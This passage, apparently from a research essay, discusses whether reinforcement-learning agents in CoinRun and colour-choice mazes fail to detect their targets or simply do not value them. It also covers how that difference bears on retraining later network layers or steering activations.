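An agent that relies entirely on the green channel will go to the yellow gem rather than the red line because it can't see the red line. By the argument from blindness, the agent has no preference between the two objects, although an observer would call its behaviour a preference for colour over shape. If the line is green instead, the agent can see both objects and may choose the line for its shape.

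The results broadly fit this explanation. In mazes with textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. On black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, a relationship that accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour comes from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which can change with the training seed.

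The explanation leaves much of the variation unaccounted for, and one experiment contradicts its simplest form. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, which look equally bright in that channel. All the agents should have chosen the line for its shape, but they split roughly evenly, and the researchers do not know why. Some agents may have avoided the yellow line because it contains green, since agents trained on a red line showed signs of avoiding green and blue lines.

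At least one agent seems to have had a real preference. It chose a red line over a yellow gem, which shows that it could find the red line and would go for it, yet it chose a green line over the red one. The CoinRun agent has shown no similar pattern with coins.

### When reward decides what an agent detects

There may be no firm distinction between not detecting the coin and not caring about it, because the same training produces both. PPO strengthens a response to an object when the response helps the agent earn reward. An agent might then fail to detect the coin because coins never mattered to its choices, which would make the failure a kind of indifference.

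Masatlioglu and colleagues allow for something similar in people. A shopper may decide what to look at by weighing the expected benefit against the effort, in which case her inattention partly reflects her preferences. They accept that someone judging what is good for her could consider this, but only with a more specific model of how she decides what to look at.

For CoinRun, that account is fairly clear, and it doesn't suggest that the agent values coins little. The coin was the only source of reward, but the agent could reach it by heading for the wall, so it didn't need to detect the coin. If it never did, it hasn't weighed the coin against anything else.

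Training can weaken a detector and its influence on the actor together, and when both are faint, there may be no sharp answer to which one makes the agent ignore the target. But weak detection and weak influence are still different conditions, even when they have the same origin. Two agents that run past every coin because of the same training history can respond differently when a researcher edits or retrains them.

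### What retraining and steering need

Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that a firm with an unpopular product needs a different strategy if shoppers dislike it than if they haven't noticed it. Similarly, how to repair an agent that runs past coins depends on whether it detects them. If its middle layers represent the coin in a form that later layers can use, a researcher could freeze the middle layers and retrain only the later ones on levels where the coin has been moved.

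If the coin's position can't be decoded from the output of the frozen layers, retraining only the later layers can't make the agent go to the coin. But retraining them doesn't require a ready-made coin detector in the frozen layers, because the later layers might build one from scattered traces of the coin's colour, as a probe can.

Steering leaves the later layers unchanged, so it also requires that they already respond to the target signal. Editing the cheese channels moved the mouse only because those layers already responded to the cheese signal. If a CoinRun agent detects coins but its actor does not use that signal, strengthening the signal might not move the character. Retraining the later layers could still work.
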